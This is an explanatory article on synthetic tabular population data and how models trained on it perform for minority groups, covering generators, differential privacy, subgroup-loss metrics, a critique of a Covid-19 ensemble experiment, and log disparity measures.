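# How models trained on synthetic population data perform for minority groups

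## Synthetic tables, minority groups and how harm to them is measured

Synthetic population data are tables of artificial people. Each row looks like a line from a census, survey or hospital register, with details such as age, occupation and diagnosis, but does not describe a real person. A statistical office or research group makes such a table by fitting a model, the generator, to real records and sampling new rows from it. The table is meant to give anyone who analyses it, or trains a prediction model on it, roughly the result that the real records would have given. This often works for a population as a whole, but it tends to work less well for small groups, and the usual checks on a synthetic table can easily miss that.

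A minority group here is any small part of the population, defined by one attribute (a rare category in the race column) or several (Black women over 80). Its size matters as much as its definition, because groups that make up 10% and 0.1% of the population face rather different problems.

### Why anyone uses artificial records

*Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* (Turner, Stoel and de Wolf, 2026) traces synthetic data to the statistician Donald Rubin. In 1993 he proposed that agencies publish several model-generated datasets in place of confidential records, with rules for combining the results so that they reflect the model's uncertainty. The paper uses "synthetic" only for individual-level rows generated by a statistical model fitted to real individual-level rows. This excludes placeholder rows for testing software and rows drawn from published averages.

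Real records are hard to get. *Protecting patient privacy in tabular synthetic health data* (Pilgram, Ko and colleagues, 2025) cites five studies of how often researchers obtained individual-level data from the authors who held them, with success rates of 58, 46, 25, 14 and 0%. Data holders can release a synthetic version to everyone at once. Health Data Insight's *Simulacrum*, which imitates the cancer records of England's National Disease Registration Service, is free to download. LNDS, Luxembourg's national data service, worked on a synthetic census table so that researchers could explore the data and form hypotheses while they waited for access to the original.

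How much a flaw matters depends on what people do with the table. The Czech health system has synthetic registries that exist only to let researchers write and test database queries, which authorised staff then run on the real data. Komenda, Klimeš and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of a National Synthetic Data Infrastructure for Privacy-Preserving Analytical Workflows*, explain that these registries contain only the 100 most frequent diagnosis groups and the 100 most frequent provider specialisations, so a patient with a rare disease cannot appear in them. This omission does no harm when testing a query, but it would ruin a table meant for training a diagnostic model. The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) tells users to expect errors in any synthetic table and asks producers to write down which uses it suits. For example, *Leveraging Synthetic Data to Facilitate Research*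 reports that synthetic English cancer data closely match the real registry on simple statistics for general cancer cohorts, but cautions about specialised cohorts and analyses with many variables.

### The generators

Marginal-based generators build synthetic data from marginals, which are tables of counts for one attribute or a few together, such as the number of people in each region, or the number in each age band who hold a degree. *DP-2Stage* (2024) describes how two well-known examples, MST and AIM, both select some marginals, measure them with random noise, and build a joint distribution that agrees with the measurements. MST selects pairs of attributes that form a tree, so it keeps nine of the 45 column pairs in a ten-column table. PrivBayes uses a directed network in which each attribute depends on a few others. AIM begins with one-way marginals only, which treats every attribute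 as independent, and then adds the marginals expected to bring the most improvement, as *AIM* (2022) describes. All these generators assume no relation between attributes beyond what the measured marginals imply. They are simple and hard to beat under a privacy guarantee, and in *DP-2Stage*'s own comparison they did better than private language-model generators on most measures.

A generative adversarial network, or GAN, is a pair of neural networks trained against each other. The generator turns random numbers into rows, and the discriminator scores rows as real or fake. GANs are known to reproduce small groups poorly. *Modeling Tabular data using Conditional GAN* (Xu, Cuesta-Infante and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 636 of the 1,048 categorical columns in its data, a single category filled more than 90% of the rows. If the generator never produces a rare category, a failure called mode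 dropping, the overall distribution barely changes. The discriminator then has almost nothing to detect, so training does little to bring the category back. The paper's own GAN, CTGAN, counters this during training by picking a column at random and then a value in that column with probability proportional to the logarithm of its count. If a column has 9,900 rows of one value and 100 of another, the rare value comes up in about a third of the draws from that column instead of 1%. CTGAN returns to the original frequencies when it generates data. The condition covers only one column at a time, so a group defined only by a combination of columns gets no direct boost.

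A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder, which compresses each row into a short list of numbers, and a decoder, which turns such lists back into rows. Feeding random lists to the decoder produces synthetic records. Training is more stable than for GANs, but the output is often too smooth, according to *Generative AI-Based Monte Carlo Simulation for Method Evaluation Using Synthetic Multilevel Data* (2026). In *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues (2026) attribute the danger for subgroups to the single-peaked distribution that a simple VAE imposes on its random lists. This distribution can blur distinct populations together.

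A diffusion model is trained to remove noise from real rows step by step, and it generates new rows by applying the same process to pure noise. TabDDPM is the standard example for tables. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* (2026) credits diffusion models with strong potential against mode dropping. Bi and colleagues are more cautious, saying that coverage of small groups depends on the training data and the sampling procedure and has to be checked. They also point to a setting called guidance, which makes rows fit a requested label more closely but reduces the variety among them. A synthetic table could then contain enough rows for a group, but those rows could be too similar to each other.

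Some generators of synthetic tables use language models. GReaT, which *LLM-as-a-Discriminator* (2026) describes, rewrites each row as a sentence (something like "age is 39, occupation is clerk, income is low"), fine-tunes a language model on those sentences and has it write more. The model also retains what it learned from its earlier training text. This could help when a group has few real rows, but it could equally well introduce stereotypes. *A Comprehensive Survey of Synthetic Tabular Data Generation* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a method, CLLM, that relies on this prior knowledge.

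### Differential privacy

Sampling from a model protects nobody by itself. As van Breugel and van der Schaar (2023), in *Beyond Privacy*, note, a generator can overfit and memorise the records it trained on. Differential privacy is the usual formal safeguard, and Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, give its definition. Take two tables, D and D′, one of which contains a single extra record. A randomised program A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

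$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]+\delta .$$

The condition limits how much the probability of any published output can change if one person is missing from the data. ε sets that limit, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. With δ at zero, the two probabilities can differ by at most a factor of 1.1 when ε = 0.1, 2.7 when ε = 1, and 22,000 when ε = 10. δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. Marginal-based generators meet the condition by adding random noise to their counts, and the noise is as large for a count of 8 as for a count of 8,000.

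### Wrong share and unrealistic records

Suppose a real table has 100,000 rows, 1,000 of them for members of a minority group. A synthetic table of the same length might contain only 300 rows for that group, or none, which makes its group share wrong. Another might contain exactly 1,000 but combine jobs, diagnoses and incomes in ways that don't match the real members, so its group fidelity is poor even though the share is right. *CTTVAE* (Devic, Gierschendorf and Garson, 2026), which deals with tables with very rare outcomes, reports both problems, saying that most generators either overlook minority groups or produce samples of them that are no use for training.

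A synthetic table that understates a minority group's share hurts classifiers trained on it. Ordinary training minimises the average error over all rows, so a group with a third of the rows it should have gets a third of the weight it should have, and the classifier sees fewer examples of the group. *Evaluating the Fairness Impact of Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2022) found that logistic regression classifiers tended to make less fair predictions when the synthetic tables shrank the minority's share. Tables that kept the share were less likely to reduce fairness.

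Unrealistic records are harder to spot. In an invented example, 60% of all graduates have a high income, but only 30% of minority graduates do. A marginal-based generator measures group by degree and degree by income, but not group by income or all three attributes together. Its synthetic minority has the right number of people and graduates. But the income column depends on the degree alone, so about 60% of the synthetic minority graduates have a high income. A classifier trained on this table predicts "high income" for every graduate and is right for 30% of the real minority graduates. A flexible classifier trained on the real table would predict "low" for them and be right for 70%.

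No single row in that table is absurd. Where a synthetic row is absurd, such as Shi and colleagues' example of children marked as married, a simple rule can filter it out. No such rule catches a poor graduate whom the generator has recorded as rich. Bi and colleagues also warn that a generator can match the overall marginals and still distort small subpopulations.

A group's wrong share of rows is also much easier to fix than a wrong relation. Andrey and colleagues call it a trivial problem for generators that model the group attribute explicitly, because the user can request as many rows of a group as needed. In the invented example, a model trained on ten times as many minority rows would only learn the wrong relation more firmly.

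### Subgroup loss and the fairness gap

The standard test of a synthetic table for machine learning is "train on synthetic, test on real" (TSTR), a name from *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs* (2017). The researcher splits the real records, fits the generator on one part, samples a synthetic table, trains a classifier on that table, and scores the classifier on the real records that the generator never saw. The reverse, training on real records and testing on synthetic ones, can give a high score even if the generator has dropped a group, because the synthetic test set then has no members of that group for the classifier to get wrong.

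A TSTR score means little without a baseline, so the researcher trains the same kind of classifier on the real training records as well. Call the two the real-trained and the synthetic-trained model. For a group *g*, the subgroup loss is the performance of the real-trained model on the group's real test records minus the performance of the synthetic-trained model on the same records:

$$L_g = M_{\text{real}}(g) - M_{\text{syn}}(g).$$

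*M* can be accuracy or another score, commonly AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A positive loss means that a model with access to the real data would have served the group better.

The fairness gap is a model's performance on the majority minus its performance on the minority. Many fairness studies report only this gap, which doesn't measure how performance on the minority differs between models. Here are three invented classifiers, with accuracies in percent, for a population that is 90% majority and 10% minority.

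| Training table | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Overall accuracy | Fairness gap | Minority's subgroup loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real records | 90 | 80 | 89.0 | 10 | – |
| Synthetic table A | 80 | 74 | 79.4 | 6 | 6 |
| Synthetic table B | 90 | 77 | 88.7 | 13 | 3 |

Judged by the fairness gap, table A is the best of the three, better even than the real records. Its minority members get the worst predictions in the whole table. Moving from A to B halves their loss and more than doubles the gap. The algebra behind this is short. Subtract the real-trained model's gap from the synthetic-trained model's gap and the terms rearrange to

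$$\text{change in gap} = L_{\text{minority}} - L_{\text{majority}}.$$

So the gap narrows whenever the majority loses more than the minority, however much the minority loses. Andrey and colleagues base their formal definition of disparate impact on this difference in losses. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) calls equality that comes from making people worse off "levelling down", and demonstrates it with standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits.

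*Memisis* (2026) compares generators of synthetic tables on a small psychiatric dataset, where the task is to tell schizophrenia from affective disorder. One generator, PATE-GAN, led to the lowest false positive rates across racial groups, but also to much poorer predictions overall. A classifier that never diagnosed schizophrenia would have a false positive rate of zero for every race, so a low rate alone is weak evidence that a generator is fair.

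### What an average leaves out

Overall accuracy is the average of the group accuracies, each weighted by the group's share of the test records, so the drop in overall accuracy is the same weighted average of the groups' drops. If a group that makes up 1% of the test records loses 15 points of accuracy and no other group loses any, overall accuracy falls by 0.01 × 15 = 0.15 points.

On a test set of 10,000 records, that is 15 extra mistakes among the same 100 people, which lowers the overall score from, say, 85.00% to 84.85%. The standard error of an 85% accuracy on 10,000 records is about 0.36 points, more than twice the drop, so a reader who saw only the two overall scores would attribute the difference to chance. If accuracy for the other 99% rose by 0.16 points, the overall score would even go up. Synthetic Covid-19 records from Mexico produced a real loss that was hidden in this way.

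Errors can also cancel across subgroups. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026), on artificial survey respondents, notes that a synthetic sample can match the population mean but be wrong for every subgroup. For example, if true support for a policy is 40% in one group and 60% in another of equal size, the mean is 50%, and a synthetic sample that gives 50% for both groups has the same mean.

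Overall AUROC is not even a weighted average of the groups' AUROCs. It compares positive and negative cases across the whole test set, so many of the pairs consist of one person from the minority and one from the majority. The score therefore reflects both how well the model ranks people within each group and how it ranks one group against the other, and a group's own AUROC cannot be calculated from it.

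## Covid-19 records from Mexico: a loss that the average hides

A good overall score can hide a loss for small groups, as an experiment on Mexican Covid-19 records shows. *Synthetic Data, Real Errors* (van Breugel, Qian and van der Schaar, 2023) trained classifiers on synthetic versions of the records and tested them on small groups of real patients. For most of those groups, a classifier trained on one synthetic table did worse than one trained on the real records. As a remedy, the paper proposed training on many synthetic tables, which for small groups did even better than training on the real records. Both results are weaker than they first appear, mostly because of the metric and the comparator.

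### The data and the groups

The Mexican government published the records in a file with 1,048,575 rows, one per patient, and 21 columns. Baselight's *COVID-19 Dataset*, a copy on a data-hosting site, lists columns for age, sex and pregnancy, eleven yes-or-no columns for illnesses and risk factors, and others for details such as hospital admission, intubation and date of death.

Van Breugel and colleagues used only a small part of this file. They split the real records into a training part and a test part, fitted CTGAN to 2,000 training rows and generated 2,000 synthetic rows. They then trained a small neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units each on the synthetic rows and scored it on the real test rows. For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on the 2,000 real training rows. They repeated everything after the split ten times with different random seeds.

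They looked for minority groups one column at a time. In each categorical column, they took the smallest category that held more than 0.5% and less than 20% of patients, and skipped the column if no category fell in that range. From the age column, they took the oldest 10% of patients.

In this file, the rule mostly picks out patients with a medical condition, such as asthma or a weakened immune system. The file has no column for ethnicity or income, so the experiment can't show anything about ethnic minorities or poor patients. The groups also overlap. An 80-year-old with lung disease and kidney disease could belong to three of them, so a result for "most groups" is weaker evidence than it would be if the groups were separate. The file codes missing answers as 97 or 99, and one of these codes could count as a group if left in.

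Each group is defined by a single column, and CTGAN's training procedure boosts groups of this kind. Models could well perform worse for groups defined by several columns, such as pregnant women with diabetes, than for any group the experiment measured.

For most of the groups, the network trained on one synthetic table was less accurate than the one trained on the real data. Van Breugel and colleagues chart accuracy relative to the real-trained model, but their text gives only the direction of the difference. They report that the two models performed similarly overall.

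### Comparable in accuracy, perhaps, but not in AUROC

That last remark fits badly with the paper's own figures. On the same dataset and set-up, the network trained on real data had an overall AUROC of 0.928, and the network trained on one synthetic table had 0.869. The real-trained network therefore ranks a random positive case below a random negative one 7% of the time, compared with 13% for the synthetic-trained network. This drop in AUROC was the largest among the four datasets in the experiment that hold real records.

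The likely explanation is that the group results are in accuracy, which can barely change while AUROC falls a lot. For example, *Predicting Severe COVID-19 Requiring Hospitalization with Machine Learning*, a study of the same Mexican file in a student journal, tested a crude rule that predicts hospital admission for anyone who is over 60 or has pneumonia. The rule had an accuracy of 84.2% and an AUROC of 0.827, while the study's best classifier had an accuracy of 86.8% and an AUROC of 0.900. Many people would call the 2.6-point difference in accuracy comparable performance, but the 0.073 difference in AUROC is larger than the one between the real-trained and synthetic-trained networks. So the average probably hid the loss from someone who looked at accuracy, but the loss was clear in the AUROC.

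Using accuracy also makes the group results harder to interpret. In an invented example, 90% of patients are young and the rest are old. Hospital admission is needed for 5% of the young patients and half of the old ones. Two models both predict "home" for every young patient, so both are right for 95% of them. For old patients, one model is right 80% of the time and the other 70%. Their overall accuracies are 93.5% and 92.5%, which look comparable despite the ten-point gap for old patients.

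The generator in this example may have blurred the relation between illness and admission equally for old and young patients, with the damage appearing only where admission was already hard to predict. Many of the groups in the Mexican experiment consist of old or chronically ill patients, so the same thing could easily have happened there. Van Breugel and colleagues do not state which column their classifier predicts, so it is hard to know how much of the loss this explains. AUROC within each group would help to settle the question. The loss is equally real for patients whatever its cause, but the cause matters for fixing it.

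### The Deep Generative Ensemble

Van Breugel and colleagues trace the problem to uncertainty about the generator. Training CTGAN twice on the same 2,000 rows, from different random starting weights, produces two different generators. They tend to agree where real rows are plentiful and disagree where real rows are scarce. A person who receives one synthetic table sees the output of only one generator, and cannot tell which patterns come from real patients and which are accidents of that training run.

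They write this as an integral. Let *D*ᵣ be the real records, θ the parameters of a generator, *D*ₛ a synthetic table, and *T* anything that a user calculates from the table, such as the predicted risk for one patient. Then

$$p(T\mid D_r)=\iint p(T\mid D_s)\,p(D_s\mid\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D_r)\,dD_s\,d\theta .$$

The term p(θ | *D*ᵣ) is how plausible each setting of the generator's parameters is, given the real records. The term p(*D*ₛ | θ) is the probability that a generator with those parameters produces a particular table. The term p(*T* | *D*ₛ) covers the randomness that remains once the table is fixed, since a neural network trained twice on the same table gives slightly different predictions. The integral averages over all plausible generators and all the tables they might produce. Treating one synthetic table as real replaces this average with a single draw.

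Nobody can calculate the integral exactly for a neural generator. The Deep Generative Ensemble approximates it by sampling:

1. Train K generators on the same real rows, each from a different random start.
2. Draw one synthetic table from each generator.
3. Train one classifier on each table.
4. For a new patient, average the K predicted probabilities.

Suppose five classifiers, each trained on a different table, give a patient with a rare condition risks of 0.9, 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The average is 0.44, so the one classifier that would have marked the patient as high-risk no longer determines the result. The spread is also a warning that the prediction depends on which table was used. In tests on simple two-dimensional data, van Breugel and colleagues found that 20 classifiers trained on the same table were overconfident in regions with little data, while classifiers trained on 20 different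 tables varied much more and were not overconfident there.

The idea comes from deep ensembles, which do the same for ordinary prediction networks. Van Breugel and colleagues concede that a few training runs only crudely approximate the full range of plausible generators.

The table below gives overall AUROCs on the real Covid-19 test rows. The generators were CTGAN, TVAE (a variational autoencoder for tables), ADS-GAN (a GAN designed for privacy) and a normalising flow, which turns random numbers into rows through a chain of reversible steps. The network trained on real data had an AUROC of 0.928 in every case.

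| Classifier trained on | CTGAN | TVAE | ADS-GAN | Normalising flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One table, one network | 0.869 | 0.867 | 0.881 | 0.595 |
| One table, average of 20 networks | 0.895 | 0.892 | 0.904 | 0.678 |
| 20 tables joined into one, one network | 0.895 | 0.886 | 0.897 | 0.786 |
| Ensemble of 5 tables | 0.926 | 0.917 | 0.928 | 0.852 |
| Ensemble of 20 tables | 0.942 | 0.934 | 0.943 | 0.923 |

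An ensemble trained on five CTGAN tables predicted almost as well as a model trained on the real records, and an ensemble trained on 20 predicted better. Training on one table from the normalising flow was barely better than guessing, but training on 20 was nearly as good as training on the real records. Across the study's five other datasets, 20 CTGAN tables gave better results than the real records only on Adult, a US census table used to predict income (0.889 against 0.870). On the other four, the results were about the same or slightly worse.

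For minority groups in the Mexican data, the ensemble consistently beat the network trained on real data. Van Breugel and colleagues checked this only with CTGAN, as they reported only overall scores for the other three generators.

### Why did it beat the real records?

The synthetic tables are more useful than the 2,000 real rows they were generated from, which is odd because they draw on no other data. Van Breugel and colleagues attribute this to data augmentation. The 20 tables contain 40,000 rows, and a network trained on many slightly different rows is less likely to memorise individual patients. They expect this to help underrepresented groups in particular.

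Much of the ensemble's performance seems to come from training separate classifiers and averaging their predictions, not just from the number of rows. A single network trained on all 40,000 rows reached only 0.895, worse than both the ensemble and the network trained on real data.

In this experiment, the model trained on real data was a single network, while the ensemble averaged 20. Van Breugel and colleagues tested whether averaging alone could explain why the ensemble beat a network trained on a single synthetic table. Averaging 20 networks trained on one table raised the AUROC from 0.869 to 0.895, well short of the ensemble's 0.942. But they did not run the same test on the real rows. The ensemble led the real-trained network by 0.014, and averaging gained 0.026 on the synthetic table. If averaging helped networks trained on the real rows a little more than half as much, the ensemble's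 lead would disappear.

Another of their experiments, on how confident the models are, did use an ensemble for the real records (29 networks, according to the appendix). The generative ensemble performed on a par with the real-trained one, and better in some cases. This fits the suspicion that part of the advantage on minority groups came from comparing 20 networks with one. It is not a direct test, because the experiment measured accuracy only on the test rows each model was most confident about and did not break the results down by group.

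Räisä and Honkela (2024), in *A Bias–Variance Decomposition for Ensembles over Multiple Synthetic Datasets*, worked out which errors an average over *m* synthetic tables can remove. For squared error, their result is

$$\text{error}=\frac{\text{MV}+\text{SDV}}{m}+\text{RDV}+(\text{SDB}+\text{MB})^2+\text{noise}.$$

MV (model variance) comes from chance in which rows a generator produces, SDV (synthetic data variance) from differences between one trained generator and the next, and RDV (real data variance) from chance in which real records the researchers had. SDB (synthetic data bias) is the generator's systematic error, and MB (model bias) is the classifier's. Noise is the unpredictable part of the outcome.

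Only the first fraction shrinks as the number of tables grows, so *m* tables give 1 − 1/*m* of the possible improvement. Two tables give half of it and ten give 90%. The formula doesn't strictly apply to AUROC, but the Covid-19 results come fairly close to it. Five CTGAN tables gave 78% of the improvement that 20 gave, compared with the 84% that the formula predicts.

Under the formula, an ensemble can outperform a single classifier trained on the real records. If the generator is perfect, averaging over many tables gives the ensemble lower model variance. But Räisä and Honkela point out that bootstrapping (drawing rows from the real table with replacement) is itself a very simple generator. A fair comparison would therefore be with 20 networks trained on 20 bootstrapped copies of the real table, which Van Breugel and colleagues did not test. These comparisons with real data matter little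 to a researcher who can't get the real records and has to choose between one synthetic table and 20. For that researcher, 20 tables are clearly better, at least overall.

Averaging doesn't change the error terms that matter for minority groups. If every CTGAN run nearly drops a group, all 20 tables contain the same mistake, and averaging them can't remove it. The 20 generators also train on the same real rows, so they all depend on the same few members of the group.

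### Ten patients

There can be very few of those members, because 0.5% of 2,000 is ten people. A random draw of 2,000 patients would usually include somewhere between 4 and 16 members of such a group. If a quarter of the ten had the outcome, a classifier would have two or three positive cases from which to learn anything specific to the group. The real-trained network has the same ten people, so its own accuracy for the group is unreliable and may be easy to beat. The same chart also covers much larger groups, which pose very different problems. A category just under the rule's 20% limit has almost 400 people in the training table, and the oldest tenth has about 200.

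The ten runs do not remove this uncertainty because they all used the same real patients. Van Breugel and colleagues split the real records once and changed only the random seeds between runs. Another draw of 2,000 patients might give a different list of losing groups.

They do not give the size of the test set either. If it had 2,000 rows, one extra mistake would lower a ten-person group's accuracy by ten points. If it contained the rest of the file, a 0.5% group would have more than 5,000 test patients, and chance in the test set would have little effect on its measured accuracy.

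The full file has about 500 times as many rows as the training table, which was small by choice. A health ministry that fitted a generator to the full file would have thousands of patients in even the smallest of these groups, so the loss might be much smaller. The experiment is therefore better evidence about small hospital registries than about national ones.

Van Breugel and colleagues also did not count how many members of each group CTGAN produced, so the loss could come from too few synthetic patients or from wrong relations among their attributes. A group's size does not reliably predict whether a generator will underrepresent it. *MedEqualizer* (2025) compared group shares in real and synthetic intensive-care records and found that CTGAN produced too few white patients who survived, especially older women.

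### Testing on synthetic rows

Someone who has only a synthetic table has no real records for testing a classifier. Training on 80% of the synthetic rows and testing on the other 20% can overstate how well the classifier performs on real data. Van Breugel and colleagues measured this effect in a larger set-up, with 5,000 real rows, 5,000 synthetic ones and a deeper CTGAN, and averaged the results of 20 runs. Over five datasets, the classifiers scored 0.841 on the held-back synthetic rows and 0.738 on real ones.

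A generator that overfits picks up accidental patterns from its training rows and spreads them through the whole synthetic table. The classifier learns these patterns from the 80% it trains on, and they also appear in the 20% used to test it, so its score rises even though the patterns are useless on real people. Van Breugel and colleagues call this a form of data leakage. They instead test each classifier on tables from the other generators in the ensemble, whose accidental patterns should be different.

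| Dataset | Score on real rows | Score on held-back rows of the same table | Score on rows from other generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moons (toy data) | 0.775 | 0.892 | 0.753 |
| Circles (toy data) | 0.508 | 0.819 | 0.506 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.784 | 0.775 |
| SEER (US cancer registry) | 0.711 | 0.877 | 0.769 |
| Covid-19 | 0.912 | 0.832 | 0.815 |
| Mean | 0.738 | 0.841 | 0.724 |

Much of the mean overstatement of about 0.10 comes from two toy datasets of points on a plane. On Circles, a classifier that did no better than chance on real data looked quite good on synthetic data. On the three datasets about people, the means are 0.831 on synthetic rows and 0.803 on real ones, and all of that difference comes from SEER. Adult has no overstatement, and on the Covid-19 records the synthetic test understated performance by 0.08. Testing on other generators' rows was much closer on average but even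 further off for Covid-19. A score on synthetic rows can therefore be too high or too low, and the user of a single table cannot tell which.

The error also affects the choice of classifier. Van Breugel and colleagues compared seven kinds on SEER. On real rows, logistic regression, the simplest, scored best at 0.869 and a deep neural network scored worst at 0.767. On the held-back synthetic rows, XGBoost, a more complex method based on decision trees, came first and logistic regression came fourth. Testing on tables from other generators gave the right order for all seven. That perfect ranking is a little doubtful, because the scores varied between runs by more than most of the gaps between classifiers.

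Van Breugel and colleagues did not run any of these tests group by group. A generator is most likely to produce false patterns where it has few real rows, so scores on synthetic rows could be less accurate for small groups than for the population as a whole.

### Since 2023

CTGAN dates from 2019, and there are now better generators. *Synthetic Tabular Data* (2025), a review of methods and privacy attacks, rates the diffusion model TabDDPM as far more effective than CTGAN and TVAE at preserving the statistics of a table. Räisä and Honkela tested how the choice of generator affects prediction. On a dataset of Californian house values, a neural network trained on one CTGAN table had a squared error of 0.127, and averaging over ten CTGAN tables reduced it to 0.096. Training on a single table from a diffusion model reduced the error further, to 0.065.

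It is less clear from this dataset whether an ensemble still helps once the generator is good. Ten diffusion tables reduced the network's error only from 0.0650 to 0.0635. But a nearest-neighbour predictor, which copies the value of the most similar training row, had the same error to four decimal places with one, two and five tables. That would be very unlikely with five different tables, so the diffusion model probably returned the same table several times, which makes the small gain weak evidence about ensembles.

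The same study has a better test on ACS 2018, US census survey records for which the diffusion tables evidently did differ. Over 32 tables, the error of the nearest-neighbour predictor fell from 1.55 to 0.98 and that of a random forest from 0.88 to 0.77. Ridge regression, a linear method that changes little from one table to the next, stayed at 0.87. So ensembles can still help with a newer generator, mostly for classifiers sensitive to which rows they are trained on.

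These tests include no minority groups. Neither Räisä and Honkela nor the 2025 review repeats the comparison on the Mexican groups with a diffusion model, so it remains a result about CTGAN.

Publishing 20 tables can also reveal more about the people in the real records than publishing one. Under differential privacy, the publisher can divide a fixed privacy budget among the tables, which adds more noise to each one, or make a single noisy summary of the real records and generate every table from that. With a single summary, the extra tables cause no further privacy loss, but averaging them can't remove the summary's noise. Räisä and Honkela were unsure whether extra tables would help when the publisher divides the budget, so they tested this with AIM on a reduced version of Adult at ε = 1.5. More tables almost always lowered the error, which somewhat surprised them. But they scored the test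 set as a whole, and the extra noise in each table is largest, relative to the true counts, for the smallest groups.

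## Synthetic hospital records: which patients are missing

The Mexican experiment showed a loss for small groups but not its source, because nobody counted the synthetic patients in each group. Other researchers have done this for generators trained on hospital records, mostly from the intensive-care wards of one Boston hospital. These generators have no formal privacy protection, so any shortfall comes from how they learn, not from deliberately added noise. Small groups often shrink in the synthetic data, but some grow, and some majority groups shrink. Two generators trained on the same hospital's records can err in opposite directions for the same group.

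### How a GAN loses a category

GANs are prone to mode dropping because of what they optimise:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))].$$

Here *D*(*x*) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that row *x* is real, and *G*(*z*) is the row that the generator makes from random numbers *z*. With the best possible discriminator, the generator minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and synthetic rows, which is 0 for identical distributions and ln 2 (about 0.69) for distributions with nothing in common. A generator that drops a category containing a fraction *q* of the real rows, and gets everything else right, has a divergence of about (*q*/2) ln 2. Dropping a group that makes up 0.1% of patients therefore raises the divergence by only 0.05% of its maximum. A slight misfit in the blood pressures of all the other patients could easily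 raise it more.

Training on small batches of rows also makes GANs more likely to omit rare categories. A category that makes up 0.1% of the rows is missing from about 61% of batches of 500. In such a batch the discriminator has no real example of the category, so a synthetic row that contains it looks fake, and the generator learns to avoid it.

CTGAN's conditional training makes rare values appear more often in training batches. The generator receives a chosen value as an input and is penalised if its row lacks that value, and the discriminator compares the row with real rows that have it. The discriminator also examines ten rows at a time, which makes it easier to detect when the generator keeps producing the same row.

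Conditional sampling can still fail. In a column with two values, it draws a category with 10 rows in 10,000 a fifth of the time, but those rows are the same ten people, and the generator can learn little from them except how to copy them. *Generating High-quality Privacy-preserving Synthetic Data* warns that the method may fall back on the majority values when the imbalance is extreme. Conditional sampling also boosts rare categories in only one column at a time.

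### Putting lost categories back

The same researchers propose a repair for lost categories, which they call mode patching. It leaves the trained generator alone and works on a copy:

1. Go through the categorical columns and list every category that has real rows but no synthetic ones.
2. For each missing category, copy the generator and freeze its lower layers, roughly 60–80% of them.
3. Retrain the remaining layers on the real rows with that category. If there are fewer than ten, add random real rows to make up ten.
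4. Generate ten rows from the copy and swap them for ten synthetic rows that have the column's commonest value.
5. Repeat until no category is missing.

The frozen layers keep what the generator has learned about the table as a whole, which retraining on a few rows could otherwise erase.

The researchers tested patching with CTGAN and TVAE on three public tables: 30,000 credit-card clients, 70,000 patients in a cardiovascular dataset, and Adult. CTGAN dropped no categories. TVAE dropped categories from four columns of the credit table and one column of Adult. The dropped categories held 0.058% of the real credit records (about 17 clients) and 0.003% of the real Adult records (one or two people). Patching restored all the missing categories.

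This is decent evidence that CTGAN's conditioning works for single columns, at least after careful tuning (the researchers tried 50 settings per table). It is much weaker evidence that patching helps anyone. If a category has one real member, nine of the ten rows used for retraining describe other people chosen at random. If all ten replacement rows then carry the category, the table has ten people in it instead of one. The paper does not measure accuracy for people in the restored categories.

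The detector also checks only one column at a time, although the paper's definition of mode dropping treats a mode as a full combination of categories. A table with plenty of Black patients, women and over-80s, but no Black women over 80, would therefore pass.

Synthetic data can also lose some kinds of patients while keeping every category. The researchers measured the density around each record using the distance to its 20 nearest real neighbours on the numerical columns. The variance of this density was 30.7 in the real cardiovascular table and about 6.3 in the CTGAN and TVAE versions. The generators had smoothed away the tightest clusters and the most isolated patients. Several simple classifiers nevertheless had a higher AUROC when trained on the synthetic rows, with gains of 5–8% for some linear models. The researchers think the smoother table is good for the average patient but may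 be bad for unusual ones.

### Log disparity

Counting missing patients needs a measure that works for groups of any size. Bhanot, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *The Problem of Fairness in Synthetic Healthcare Data*, borrowed one from research on clinical trials, where it shows whether the participants resemble the population that the trial is meant to represent. If a group's share is *p*, its odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). With *p*ᵣ for the share in the real table and *p*ₛ for the share in the synthetic one,

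$$\text{log disparity}=\ln\frac{p_S/(1-p_S)}{p_R/(1-p_R)}.$$

If a group's share falls from 10% to 5%, its odds fall from 0.111 to 0.053, which gives an odds ratio of 0.47 and a log disparity of −0.75. A rise from 5% to 10% gives +0.75. A log disparity of zero means the share has not changed.

Bhanot and colleagues call a group adequately represented if the odds ratio is between 0.9 and 1.11 (a log disparity within about ±0.11), and highly under- or over-represented if it is below 0.8 or above 1.25 (a log disparity beyond ±0.22). The 0.8 threshold comes from a rule of thumb in US employment law that a group's rate of favourable outcomes should be at least 80% of another group's.

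Small differences can arise by chance, so they also test each one:

$$z=\frac{p_S-p_R}{\sqrt{p(1-p)\left(\frac{1}{n_S}+\frac{1}{n_R}\right)}}.$$

Here *p* is the group's share in the two tables combined, and *n*ₛ and *n*ᵣ are the numbers of rows. A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 is significant at the 5% level. The fall from 10% to 5% gives *z* = −4.2 if each table has 1,000 rows, but only −1.3 if each has 100.

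Each combination of race, age, sex and survival is tested separately, and 80 tests at the 5% level would produce about four false alarms even with a perfect generator. Bhanot and colleagues therefore apply the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected proportion of false alarms among the groups it flags. It sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*-th with 0.05 × *k*/*m*.

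The test is weakest for small groups, which matter most here. If a group has 40 of 40,000 real patients and 28 of 40,000 synthetic ones, it is 30% smaller in the synthetic data. Its log disparity is −0.36, well into the "highly under-represented" range, but *z* is only −1.5, so a reader who looks only at significant results would miss the loss.

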